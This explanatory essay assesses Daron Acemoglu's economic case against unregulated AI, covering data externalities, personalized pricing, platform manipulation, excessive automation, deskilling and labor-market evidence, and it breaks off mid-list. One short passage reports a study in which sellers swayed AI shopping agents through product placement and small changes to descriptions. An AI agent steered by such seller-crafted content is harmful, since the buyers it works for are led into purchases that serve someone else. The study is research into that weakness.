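# Daron Acemoglu's "Harms of AI": how to judge the economic and political case against unregulated AI

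## What Acemoglu claims and what would have to be true

*Harms of AI* is an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu on how unregulated artificial intelligence could harm consumers, workers and democratic politics. Acemoglu is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His work includes models of how innovations spread and measurements of how robots affect jobs, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024). In 2024 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024).

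Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2021) came out that September as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He presented it in October at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and discussed it with the economist Anton Korinek on December 13 at a Brookings event, *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021). Oxford University Press published it online on July 18, 2023, as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

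The handbook version of *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2023) sorts the harms into three groups. On control of information, Acemoglu worries that companies gather too much personal data, that a firm with better data than its rivals can escape price competition, and that platforms learn enough about people's weaknesses to sell them things they will regret buying. On work, he argues that firms automate past the point where society benefits and neglect uses of AI that would create new tasks for people. He adds that workers may lose their judgment when machines take over the simpler parts of a job, and that employers monitor staff too much. On politics, he expects AI-driven social media to build echo chambers and crowd out serious discussion, surveillance to help governments stop protest, and automation to take away the leverage workers have while production still needs them. A shorter list of other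 concerns includes biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and superintelligent machines.

Acemoglu hedges all of this. He calls the arguments theoretical and writes that the evidence is not yet enough to show whether the mechanisms matter in practice. He describes AI as "a hugely promising technological platform" and points out that corporate power, falling wages at the bottom and political polarization were problems before it arrived. He thinks the costs are avoidable because they come from choices that companies and governments make about the technology, not from the technology itself. He also warns against blocking new technologies, which governments and interest groups have done in the past with disastrous results for growth. He goes further only in the conclusion, where he says he believes several of the costs are real and may multiply. That is a personal judgment that does not follow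 from the models alone. Acemoglu (2026), in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, was still calling for a change of course in July 2026.

"AI" in the essay means something somewhat narrower than it does today. In the slides for his BIS talk, *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) defined it as the use of machine learning and other statistical techniques on very large, unstructured data sets to learn "narrow tasks". In practice this mostly meant prediction, such as whether a shopper will buy, whether a borrower will default, or which post will keep a user scrolling. Today's large language models also learn by prediction, but a single model can write, translate, program and answer questions across most fields, whereas an older system did one job. Agents built on these models take a goal and work through many steps, running code, browsing the web or making purchases with little human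 direction. These changes cast more doubt on some of the essay's assumptions than on others, above all the assumption that AI would add little to productivity.

### Private gain and social cost

Much of the argument relies on four economic terms. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. When a bar makes money by playing loud music until two in the morning, the sleep lost by the family upstairs is an externality.

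*Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would have paid, minus what they paid. A woman who would have paid up to $80 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $50 has a surplus of $30. A seller who knew the most she would pay would charge her $80.

Economists use *rent* to mean income above what it takes to keep a worker or firm in its present activity. A warehouse worker who earns $24 an hour but would stay for $20 has a rent of $4 an hour.

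The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose a bakery has $200,000 left after paying for flour and power, and $120,000 of that goes to wages. Its labor share is 60 percent. If new ovens raise the $200,000 to $300,000 and the wage bill to $150,000, the bakers earn more, but the labor share falls to 50 percent. So a falling labor share doesn't prove that workers have become poorer.

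Most of Acemoglu's models share the same structure. A firm or government decides how to use AI based on its own gain, while other people bear some of the losses. It goes ahead whenever its gain after paying its own costs, *b*, is above zero, but society as a whole comes out ahead only when *b* is larger than the net loss to everyone else, *e*. Any use with *b* positive but smaller than *e* therefore goes ahead and leaves people worse off in total.

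Employee monitoring is a simple example, here with invented numbers. A company pays $40,000 a year for a system that tracks its staff. Output rises by $10,000, and the company cuts pay by $50,000 because it no longer needs generous wages to keep people diligent. The company gains $20,000 and the staff lose $50,000, so together they are $30,000 worse off. The pay cut only moves money from the staff to the company, so the $40,000 system adds just $10,000 of output. Acemoglu calls this shifting rents, meaning that beyond some point monitoring brings the employer money without producing anything of matching value.

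An economist will ask why the losers do not pay the winner to stop. In the example, the staff could offer to give up $30,000 in wages if the company does not use the system, and both sides would be better off. People sometimes strike such bargains, but here the company paid generous wages to keep the staff diligent, and a pay cut would remove that incentive. In other cases the losers are millions of strangers, or do not know that they are losing anything. Acemoglu considers the objection for one of his labor models, in which workers could in principle accept lower pay to keep the tasks that teach them judgment. He answers that imperfections in the labor and credit markets would typically prevent them from paying the full price. His answer is reasonable, but it means that the argument depends heavily on the obstacles to a bargain, which differ from harm to harm.

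It also matters whether a harm reduces total output or only redistributes it. In Acemoglu's pricing model, buyers lose while total output rises. Someone who cares about who gets the money might object strongly to that result, even though someone who cares only about total output would not. Acemoglu counts both kinds as harms, but a reader who accepts that may still want to know which kind each claim involves.

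### The direction of technology

Acemoglu thinks misuse is only part of the problem and that the next round of inventions is unlikely to fix it. His reason is the *direction of technology*, meaning which uses of a technology receive research and investment, as distinct from how fast it advances. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023), a lecture to the American Economic Association, illustrates the idea with the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Their advances led both to synthetic fertilizer, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the large-scale production of more powerful explosives, which killed millions. Spending is a poor guide to which inventions do the most good. Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, for which Acemoglu finds no well-established evidence of effectiveness.

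AI offers the same kind of choice. For schools, developers can build software that grades essays in place of the teacher, or software that helps the teacher fit the material to each pupil's difficulties. Acemoglu reminded his BIS audience that computing pioneers such as Norbert Wiener and J. C. R. Licklider wanted the second kind of technology, machines that would make people more capable.

Why would research go the wrong way? *Distorted Innovation* contains five reasons:

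- Some technologies impose costs on outsiders that their makers do not pay, as fossil fuels do.
- Research chases high markups, meaning prices far above the cost of production. Acemoglu's example is a melanoma drug that sold for $120,000 per course of treatment and extended life by about four months.
- Researchers have tastes and reputations to look after, and in AI many of them prize matching human performance.
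- Technologies change who is rich and who is poor, and sellers have no reason to take that into account.
- Firms can fail to coordinate on a better alternative that none of them would pursue alone.

Acemoglu argues that private firms are best at experimenting and inventing, but that the incentives they face can be systematically wrong. Many people think markets direct innovation well enough, and he cites one of them, the science writer Matt Ridley, who holds that governments hamper innovation whenever they try to steer it. Acemoglu grants that attempts to pick winning industries have often failed, so he concentrates on outside costs and markups, which economists can at least try to measure. A government can correct for a measured cost without knowing which invention will succeed.

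Acemoglu concludes that, without regulation, innovation in AI will tend to amplify harm rather than correct it. His reasoning starts with a use of AI that is profitable because the harm falls on others. The companies that profit will pay for better tools of the same kind, while the people harmed would like tools that protect them but have far less money to spend. AI researchers work on what is better funded, so the harmful use becomes cheaper and more effective. Its market then grows, and the cycle repeats.

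This may not hold where the injured side has money or a protective tool is cheap to make, because a market for protection can then appear, as it did for ad blockers. Employers should likewise want tools that help workers. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) acknowledge that one would expect firms to seize on such tools, which let them get more value from the same inputs. They think this is not happening, and blame poor incentives, the tendency of research to continue along paths already taken, and an ideology in computer science that treats machines surpassing all human abilities as the highest goal. They also concede that no authoritative estimates exist and that their reading rests on anecdotal evidence. This is a weak spot in their argument. Acemoglu himself warned in his 2023 lecture that it is hard to establish objectively whether a research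 community's enthusiasm is a fad, and such enthusiasm is a good part of what he complains about in AI.

### Competition and early regulation

Competition is the standard remedy for a company's bad behavior, and it works when the people harmed are customers who know about the harm and can switch to a rival. It works badly when the harm falls on third parties, because rivals have the same reason to cause it, and a firm that holds back may lose business to one that does not. Acemoglu finds that a second platform can make excessive data collection worse, and that social networks competing for attention may each build echo chambers. He makes a partial exception for pricing, where competition can help buyers if each firm can learn about the other's customers and the two do not collude.

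In a shorter summary for the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu wrote more bluntly that antitrust is not the most potent tool and certainly not a sufficient one, since more companies could easily mean more companies with the same business model. He has since given competition policy a somewhat larger place, and antitrust enforcement is among the nine policy directions he and his colleagues consider in the 2026 paper. The two positions are compatible, because breaking up an industry may bring in firms with different ideas about what AI is for, even if it does nothing about harm to outsiders.

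Acemoglu also wants governments to regulate AI. Under his "precautionary regulatory principle", they would slow its use in advance wherever the damage would be hard to undo. Politics is his main case, because a technology that weakens democratic scrutiny also weakens the means of regulating it afterward. For this reason, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training large language models.

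The economist Joshua Gans disagrees with this way of thinking. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he responds to Acemoglu's related proposal to confine AI systems to safe domains. Gans objects that this rule would stifle experimentation and leave what remained in the hands of a few, and that it would have prevented most present uses of AI. He would rather deal with problems as they appear. The disagreement is about whether people can repair the damage later. Gans's approach suits harms that a court or a new law can reverse, but it is much less suited to harms that weaken the public's ability to demand such a law.

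### Four tests for each harm

The harms differ so much that it makes little sense to accept or reject the essay as a whole. Four questions can help readers judge each harm separately.

1. **Does the mechanism follow from its assumptions?** Acemoglu sketches formal models in an appendix, so readers can check the steps. A model that passes shows that a harm is possible, and nothing yet about how common or how large it is.

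2. **Do the assumptions hold?** Some do a great deal of work. The pricing model, for example, has a firm with superior data that cannot also sell a standard product to everyone else, and Acemoglu notes that without this restriction the firm would compete for more customers.

3. **Does the evidence show the harm?** It has to show AI's part in it, and not only that something is going badly. American wage growth slowed in the late 1970s, while Acemoglu's own research with colleagues finds that AI activity in American workplaces picked up speed only after 2016. The earlier decades of slow growth cannot count against AI, though AI may be prolonging the trend.

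4. **Which remedy removes the cause, and would more competition do it?** If one person's data gives away her friends' secrets, a second platform will learn the same secrets, and a limit on what platforms may infer gets closer to the source. If the tax code makes software artificially cheap compared with workers, every competitor faces the same distorted prices until the legislature changes the code.

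## Does the use of personal data harm consumers?

Suppose two sisters have similar tastes, incomes and health. When one of them lets a shopping platform study her purchases, the platform also learns a good deal about the other, who never agreed to this. This is a *data externality*, which occurs when one person's shared data reveal information about someone else. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show that the second sister loses some privacy and, with it, much of her reason to protect what is left, so she will sell her own data for a low price.

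### Why data sell too cheaply

In the model, each user has a "type", a number the platform wants to predict, such as how much she would pay for a flight. Types have a variance of 1. A user's data show her type plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The platform guesses each type, and the model measures information by how much the data reduce the average squared error of the guess. With no data, the error is 1. If other people's data have already reduced it to *r*, the user's own data reduce it by a further *r*²/(1 + *r*). If nobody else shares, *r* is 1 and the reduction is 0.5.

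In this example, each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform, and each of two users values a lost unit of privacy at 1.2. Since the users lose more than the platform gains, no data should change hands. If the users had nothing in common, no data would change hands, because the platform would have to pay 0.60 for information worth 0.50 to it.

If the two types instead have a correlation of 0.9, user 2's data also give the platform 0.405 units of information about user 1, reducing its error about user 1 to 0.595. User 1's own data then add only 0.222 units, so she will accept 1.2 × 0.222, or about 0.27, for them. The same is true of user 2. The platform pays each user about 0.27, learns 0.627 units about each, and earns 0.72 after paying them. Each user receives 0.27 but loses privacy she values at 0.75. Together, the users lose 0.97 after payment, so total welfare falls by 0.25.

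If either user refuses to sell while the other sells, she still loses privacy worth 0.49 and gets no payment, which leaves her exactly as badly off as if she had sold.

At a price of 0.27, both users would also be willing to refuse if each expected the other to refuse. The model assumes that the platform can choose the outcome it prefers, but the harm doesn't depend on this assumption. The platform could pay user 1 slightly more than 0.60, enough to make her sell whatever user 2 does, and then buy from user 2 at 0.27. It would still earn about 0.39, and total welfare would fall by the same 0.25.

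Acemoglu writes in the essay that when the two users' data are very highly correlated, the price falls to approximately zero. That overstates the fall when the data are this noisy. As the correlation approaches 1, a user's own data still add a sixth of a unit, so the price falls to a third of what she would charge alone. The zero comes from an example without noise, in which one user's data reveal everything about the other. But the price does fall close to zero when there are many users. With ten nearly identical users, the same formula gives less than 2 percent of the stand-alone price, and real platforms have millions of users to compare.

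The size of the harm depends on who resembles whom. The market works efficiently if the people who care most about privacy resemble nobody else. It also works efficiently if everyone values privacy less than the platform values the information, although the platform may then keep most of the gain. Problems arise when people who don't mind sharing their data resemble people who do mind. Acemoglu and colleagues take two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.05 inside each group. Members of one group value their privacy at 0.9. If members of the other value theirs at 5, a condition in the paper implies that a correlation of just 0.08 between the groups is enough to make the data market do more harm than good. The example somewhat favors this result, because at 0.9 the willing sellers' data create hardly any gain to offset the loss.

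### Do people care about their privacy?

Many economists reject the claim that using personal data harms consumers. They argue that data improve products, predictions and innovation, and that sensible people will give up their data only if they are paid enough. They add that people ask for very little in return. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker found that MIT students were more willing to hand over their friends' real email addresses when offered free pizza.

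Acemoglu replies that data externalities would produce exactly such low prices, because a person has little left to sell once her friends' data have revealed information about her. That is correct, but prices would also be low if people did not care about privacy, so low prices can't settle the matter. It would be more informative to ask what people would pay for a rule that bound everyone. In the two-user example, each user asks 0.27 for her own data, while a rule stopping both sales would be worth 0.49 to her, even though she would lose the payment. An experiment that makes offers to one person at a time would measure only the smaller value.

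Acemoglu concedes that if data are as valuable as the industry presumes, their use may raise overall welfare despite the externalities. But he suspects that privacy matters more than this view allows, partly because companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon face little competition and can use what they know to charge more.

### When one firm knows its customers

Acemoglu examines that suspicion with a pricing model. In a simple illustration, two cereal makers sell to buyers whose tastes range from 0 (no sugar) to 1 (very sweet). Each buyer would pay α for a cereal that matches her taste exactly, and β times the squared distance less for one that doesn't. Production costs nothing, α = 10 and β = 1.

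Before AI, neither firm can tell the buyers apart. One sells an unsweetened cereal and the other a very sweet one, because firms compete less on price when their products are far apart, and both charge 1. Then the sweet-cereal firm learns the exact taste of each of its customers, who make up the upper half of the line. It makes each customer a custom cereal and charges 10, the full amount the cereal is worth to them. Its rival no longer faces a cheap competitor, so it moves its recipe to 0.25, the middle of its own half, and raises its price to 9.94.

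| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the firm that gains the data | 1 | 10 |
| Price at its rival | 1 | 9.94 |
| Profits of both firms | 1 | 9.97 |
| Consumer surplus | 8.92 | 0.02 |
| Total surplus | 9.92 | 9.99 |

Buyers lose almost all their surplus even though the cereals suit them better. The better match raises total surplus slightly, so the buyers' loss is a transfer to the firms. The rival's customers lose too, although nobody has collected data on them.

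This result depends on who sets prices last. If the personalizing firm kept its prices at 10 whatever happened, its rival could charge just under 9.44, win every buyer on the line and nearly double its earnings, from 4.97 to 9.44. The high prices would not last. But if the personalizing firm makes its offers after the rival has posted a price, it can lower each offer just enough to keep the customer, charging the buyer in the middle 9.50, for instance. A price cut would then win the rival no new customers and reduce its earnings from existing ones, so it leaves its price at 9.94. This order of moves fits an online shop that works out an offer when a customer arrives, while its competitor has a public price list. Acemoglu also has to rule out a standard product from the personalizing firm, as noted earlier.

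A more important assumption in practice is that every buyer would pay the same 10 for her ideal cereal, and that everyone buys both before and after sellers use personal data. The model therefore has no priced-out buyers whom personal prices could help. Real buyers differ in what they can afford, and a seller who knows that a customer won't buy at the list price has a reason to offer her a lower one.

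In a field experiment reported in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used randomized prices at ZipRecruiter, a recruiting site whose customers are businesses looking for staff, to work out a price for each customer. Compared with the best single price, personal prices raised expected profit by 19 percent and left customers worse off as a group, although more than 60 percent of them gained. The experiment covers only one seller, with business customers, and doesn't show how rivals would respond. It supports Acemoglu's view that customers lose overall, but counts against any suggestion that personal pricing hurts nearly every buyer.

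There is less evidence about ordinary shops. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published first findings based on documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice, among them Mastercard and McKinsey. These firms had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing retailers, and their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The findings show that sellers can buy tools to set personal prices. But the staff often used hypothetical shoppers to describe what sellers could do, and did not measure how many people paid more or estimate the harm.

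### Selling people what they will regret

A platform can also use data to choose what to show people. Acemoglu calls this *behavioral manipulation* when the platform exploits their weaknesses. His anecdotes include the chain store Target, which worked out which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products, and firms that look for "prime vulnerability moments" to advertise things people buy on impulse.

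The essay's model has two products and two periods. Suppose a woman is choosing between two fitness apps. A good app is worth 100 a month to her, and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks the first has a 50 percent chance of being good and the second 45 percent. She has a 30 percent chance of enjoying the first month with a bad app anyway, perhaps because early progress comes easily. She knows this, so a good month with the first app raises her estimate of the chance that it is good only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77 percent. The platform always charges her what she expects the app to be worth.

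Now the platform studies thousands of similar customers and discovers that the second app is one of the deceptive ones. She will enjoy it at first, and it is worthless to her. It also knows that the first app will not fool her. Here is what it can earn:

- **Offer the first app.** She pays 50. Half the time the app is good and she pays 77 for the second month. Otherwise she gives it up and pays 45 to try the other one. The platform expects about 111.
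- **Offer the second app.** She pays 45, has a good month for certain, raises her estimate to 73 percent and pays 73. The platform earns 118.

The platform therefore pushes the app that it knows will disappoint her, and she pays 118 for something worth nothing. If it had started with the first app, she would have paid about 111 on average and received 100 in value. High cereal prices only transfer money from consumers to the seller, but here a worthless app also takes the place of one that might have been good.

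The platform would still prefer the bad app even if her initial estimate for it were 40 percent. The essay's calculation also ignores that learning the first app will not fool her should make the platform more confident that the app is good. Accounting for this raises the expected 111 to about 114, which is still less than 118.

The result depends on the buyer not realizing what the platform knows, as Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. If users understood, they could treat any offer other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would be unable to use its extra knowledge. In the example, the woman would ask why the platform was showing her the app she rated second. The assumption is plausible while a technology is new, but Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation can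 persist once people get used to the technology.

Their paper, published in its final version in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025, replaces the two periods with continuous learning and many products. It uses "glossiness" to mean whatever makes a bad product look good for a while, such as the elaborate graphics and easy early wins of mobile games like Candy Crush and FarmVille. At the start, the platform can see which products are glossy and users can't. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more by steering users away from bad products, so both the platform and its users gain from its knowledge. If the gloss lasts, the platform sells glossy products at rising prices and users lose. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a summary for Brookings, treats fast learning by users as equivalent to gloss that wears off quickly. A wider choice of products can leave users worse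 off because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy one. That result requires long-lasting gloss, a large enough range of products and users who can't tell much about quality in advance.

So the same data can help or harm consumers, depending on how long a bad product keeps appealing to them. That probably differs a great deal between products such as shoes and subscriptions, and we can't tell from anecdotes about Target which case is more common.

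An AI shopping agent that works for the buyer might see through a product's gloss, but sellers can influence agents too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI models shop in a mock online store with randomized prices, ratings, labels and product positions. Position affected what the models bought, and small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its seller's market share. The study doesn't show that buyers end up with worse products. It also didn't test the case closest to Acemoglu's, an assistant whose owner earns money from what it recommends.

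### Matching remedies to causes

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a filter for data externalities. Users send their data to a trusted intermediary, which removes whatever the data reveal about people who have not agreed to share. In the two-user example, the intermediary would subtract 0.9 times user 2's data from user 1's, leaving no information about user 2. Refusing to share would then protect user 2 completely, so she would want 0.75 for her data rather than 0.27. The platform would not pay that, and the loss of 0.25 would disappear.

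The filter has two drawbacks. The intermediary needs everybody's data to do the subtraction, including the data of people who refuse to share, and the paper doesn't address who could be trusted with it. The filter can also remove most of the information about people who are willing to sell. The paper treats that information as unaffected, but this can't be right when only one of two very similar people sells, because most of what describes the seller also describes the other person. With a correlation of 0.9, the filter would cut what the platform learns about user 1, the seller, from 0.5 units to about 0.02.

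Taxing sales of personal data is a simpler but cruder remedy. A tax set separately for each person could in theory stop only the harmful sales, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy and whom they resemble. A flat tax helps if the market as a whole does more harm than good. Otherwise, it may block useful sales along with harmful ones.

Limits on use are more practical. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that companies collect only the data they need for a declared purpose and get explicit consent for anything else. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has contained similar principles since 2018. But consent leaves a gap, because the person who consents may be exposing someone else. A rule against inferring certain facts about anyone, such as pregnancy, would protect that person too.

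Warnings work best against manipulation, which succeeds only when people don't know what the platform knows. They do little about data externalities, because a well-informed user still can't stop her sister from selling data that reveals things about them both. They don't do much for the cereal buyer either, unless she can buy it for less elsewhere. New York State has nevertheless begun with a warning. Since November 2025, sellers there have had to tell shoppers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price.

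Other lawmakers have gone straight to bans on *surveillance pricing*, which Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, describes as offering two people the same product at different prices based on their personal data. Schwartz wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports a ban. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's ban on July 23, 2026, according to 6abc's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). The law, called the Fair Price Protection Act, covers data that sellers collect online and data from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in shops. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes it as a rule for groceries. The state also stopped new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS reported in *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes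 Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

Lawmakers outside New Jersey have also moved to restrict surveillance pricing. New York's legislature sent its governor a bill that would make the state the third to prohibit individualized prices for certain products and services (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). New York City's council voted overwhelmingly for a ban on the practice for goods and services, the second such ban by a city (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). In California, supporters were still trying to get a bill to the governor late in the 2026 session (CBS News, *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*).

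A ban of this kind addresses the cause of the harm in the cereal model. It also takes away the discounts that most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have received, so the case for it is stronger where sellers mainly use data to find people who will pay more. It does not prevent manipulation, because a platform that charges everyone the same price can still choose which app to show each user.

Competition helps most with prices. If both cereal makers knew every buyer's taste and could make cereal to order, they would undercut each other for every customer until the price reached zero, since the example assumes no production costs. Buyers would then have a surplus of 10, more than they had before AI. Requiring the better-informed firm to share its data with rivals could therefore help buyers, but it would also spread personal information to more companies, which people who value their privacy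 want to avoid.

Competition between platforms in the data market can raise or lower total welfare. A second platform can attract users by offering them a smaller network of similar people, whose data would reveal less about them. That may raise data prices, but it splits users between two networks and makes the service less useful to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues find cases in which total welfare is lower than under a monopoly. They also find that if people benefit enough from being on the same network, the threat that all of them will leave together can restrain a platform, and welfare is then higher under competition. For manipulation, a new entrant helps only if it can credibly promise to use data differently, and users who don't know they are being manipulated have little reason to look for such a platform.

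## Has automation gone too far?

Acemoglu's argument about work starts by dividing jobs into tasks. Handling an insurance claim means reading it, checking the policy, deciding what to pay and writing to the customer, and a firm can give each step to a person or a machine. When machines take over some steps, firms need less labor. Acemoglu calls this the *displacement effect*. Production also gets cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining steps, which is the *productivity effect*. Automation's effect on wages is the productivity effect minus the displacement effect.

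Average pay equals output per worker times the labor share, so when automation lowers the labor share, average pay falls unless output per worker rises enough to offset it. Imagine an economy with a fixed number of workers that produces 100 a year. People do 60 of its 100 equally valuable tasks and earn 60. If machines take over six of the workers' tasks, the labor share drops to 54 percent, and output has to grow by about 11 percent to keep average pay where it was.

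| | Output | Labor share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Six tasks automated, small gain | 101.2 | 54% | 54.6 |
| Six tasks automated, large gain | 115 | 54% | 62.1 |
| New tasks for people | 102 | 63% | 64.3 |

In the small-gain case, machines do the six tasks 20 percent more cheaply than people did, which adds only about 1.2 percent to output. This is *so-so automation*, which is just cheap enough for firms to adopt but raises productivity little. Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples. So-so automation is more dangerous to wages than highly productive automation because it displaces the same work but adds much less to output. By contrast, *new tasks*, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines, raise both output and the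 labor share.

New tasks also help explain why two centuries of machinery have not driven the labor share to zero. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount in their paper on pro-worker AI. Wages recovered later as railways, new factories and offices created different work. In the United States, the labor share rose over the first eight decades of the 20th century. It then fell from 58 to 52 percent of national income between 1981 and 2016, and from 74 to 46 percent of value added in manufacturing. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was professional, technical or managerial, so it did little to help machine operators without degrees.

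Acemoglu and Simon Johnson built their 2023 book *Power and Progress* on this history. They argue that better technology does not bring shared prosperity by itself, and that it matters who chooses what the technology is for. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans admired their account of how power comes from persuasion but thought they were wrong about AI.

### When the firm saves and society loses

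To show that a firm should have kept its workers, Acemoglu must establish that a worker costs the firm more than society gives up by employing her. Falling wages do not prove that the firm automated too much.

Suppose a wage floor means that a worker costs her employer 20, and a machine can do her job for 19. If she loses the job, her time has no other valuable use. Replacing her saves the firm 1, but society loses 19, because it spends 19 on a machine to do work she could have done without giving up anything else of value. The worker's loss of 20 minus the firm's gain of 1 gives the same total.

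Now suppose she could do other work worth 15, and the machine costs 5. The firm saves 15. If the other job pays her what her work is worth, she loses 5, and society gains 10. This automation hurts her too, but it would be a mistake to prevent it.

A firm will replace a worker with a machine that costs less than her wage, but society gains only if the machine also costs less than the value of what she could produce elsewhere. *Excessive automation* occurs when the machine's cost falls between the two. Competition does not prevent this, because rival firms face the same wage floor and make the same choice. The gap between her wage and that value can exist without a legal minimum wage, since any job that pays a rent (more than the worker could earn elsewhere) creates one. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks, and they point out that managers may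 even choose a technology that lowers total productivity if it gives shareholders a large enough share of the output.

A displaced worker whose labor has zero value in its next-best use is an extreme case. Many people who lose a job find a worse one after some months, so the social loss depends on how long they are out of work and how much worse the new job is. The loss will be larger in a town with one big employer than in a city that is short of workers.

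### Losing the practice that builds judgment

Acemoglu also worries about the workers who keep their jobs. We can apply his numbers to a radiologist whose patients each need a routine reading and a difficult decision. Working alone, she produces 1 unit of output a day. AI can take over the routine readings at a cost of 0.4 per unit, which frees her to make twice as many difficult decisions. If she made them as well as before, she would produce 2 units and pay 0.8 for the AI, leaving 1.2.

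But she also learned what a normal scan looks like by doing the routine readings. If specialization makes her 20 percent less productive, she produces 1.6, pays 0.64 for the AI, and net output falls from 1 to 0.96. An employer can easily miss this because skill fades slowly and her next employer bears some of the loss.

The result depends on the price of AI. With the same loss of skill, output is higher than before if AI costs less than 0.375 per unit, and at a price of 0.1 it would be 1.44. As AI gets cheaper, keeping her on routine readings requires a different justification, such as the need for someone who can notice when the machine is wrong.

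Doctors seem to lose skill in at least one setting. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. That is a relative drop of about a fifth, close to the figure in Acemoglu's example. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. The study also does not show that patients did worse when doctors had AI to help them.

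### The evidence on jobs and wages

In 2021 most of the evidence was about older machines. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), sorted American workers into 500 groups by traits such as education, age and sex. They estimated how much of each group's work consisted of routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. That share accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the variance in wage changes between the groups from 1980 to 2016. This is a lot for one factor, but the finding concerns robots and office software. It also shows only which groups' wages fell behind others', not whether there was too much automation.

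The tax code gives better grounds for suspecting that automation has gone too far. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. As a rough illustration, if taxes add 30 percent to the cost of labor and 5 percent to the cost of machines, a worker who uses $100 of society's resources costs the firm $130. The firm will then prefer a machine for the same work even if it uses up to about $124 of resources. Congress increased the tax advantage of equipment in July 2025, when it permanently let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year.

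*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and colleagues, 2022) examines the effects of AI itself, using online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised more AI jobs and cut back their other hiring. The researchers could not detect any effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

In newer studies, which cover the period since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the most worrying results are for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. By August 2026, they put employment in this group 19 percent below that of its peers, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

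French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), which found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for beginners explains at least part of the decline.

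Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Its data are unusually good because they link surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, taken in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. But the surveys came before AI agents were in wide use.

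These results can all be true. A firm that needs fewer people usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so the first sign would be fewer beginners in a workforce of roughly normal size. If this is happening, Acemoglu's concern about judgment becomes more pressing, because beginners who aren't hired don't get the practice. The American and French data fit this account better than the Canadian data do. To call the automation excessive, one would need to compare the cost of the AI with what the people who weren't hired are doing instead, and none of the studies does this.

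### Are the productivity gains still small?

So-so automation requires small gains. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise *total factor productivity*, or output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He started from a result called Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of production affected times the average cost saving there. He then multiplied four numbers:

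- AI can help with tasks that make up 20 percent of the economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within the decade.
- AI saves 27 percent of labor costs where firms use it.
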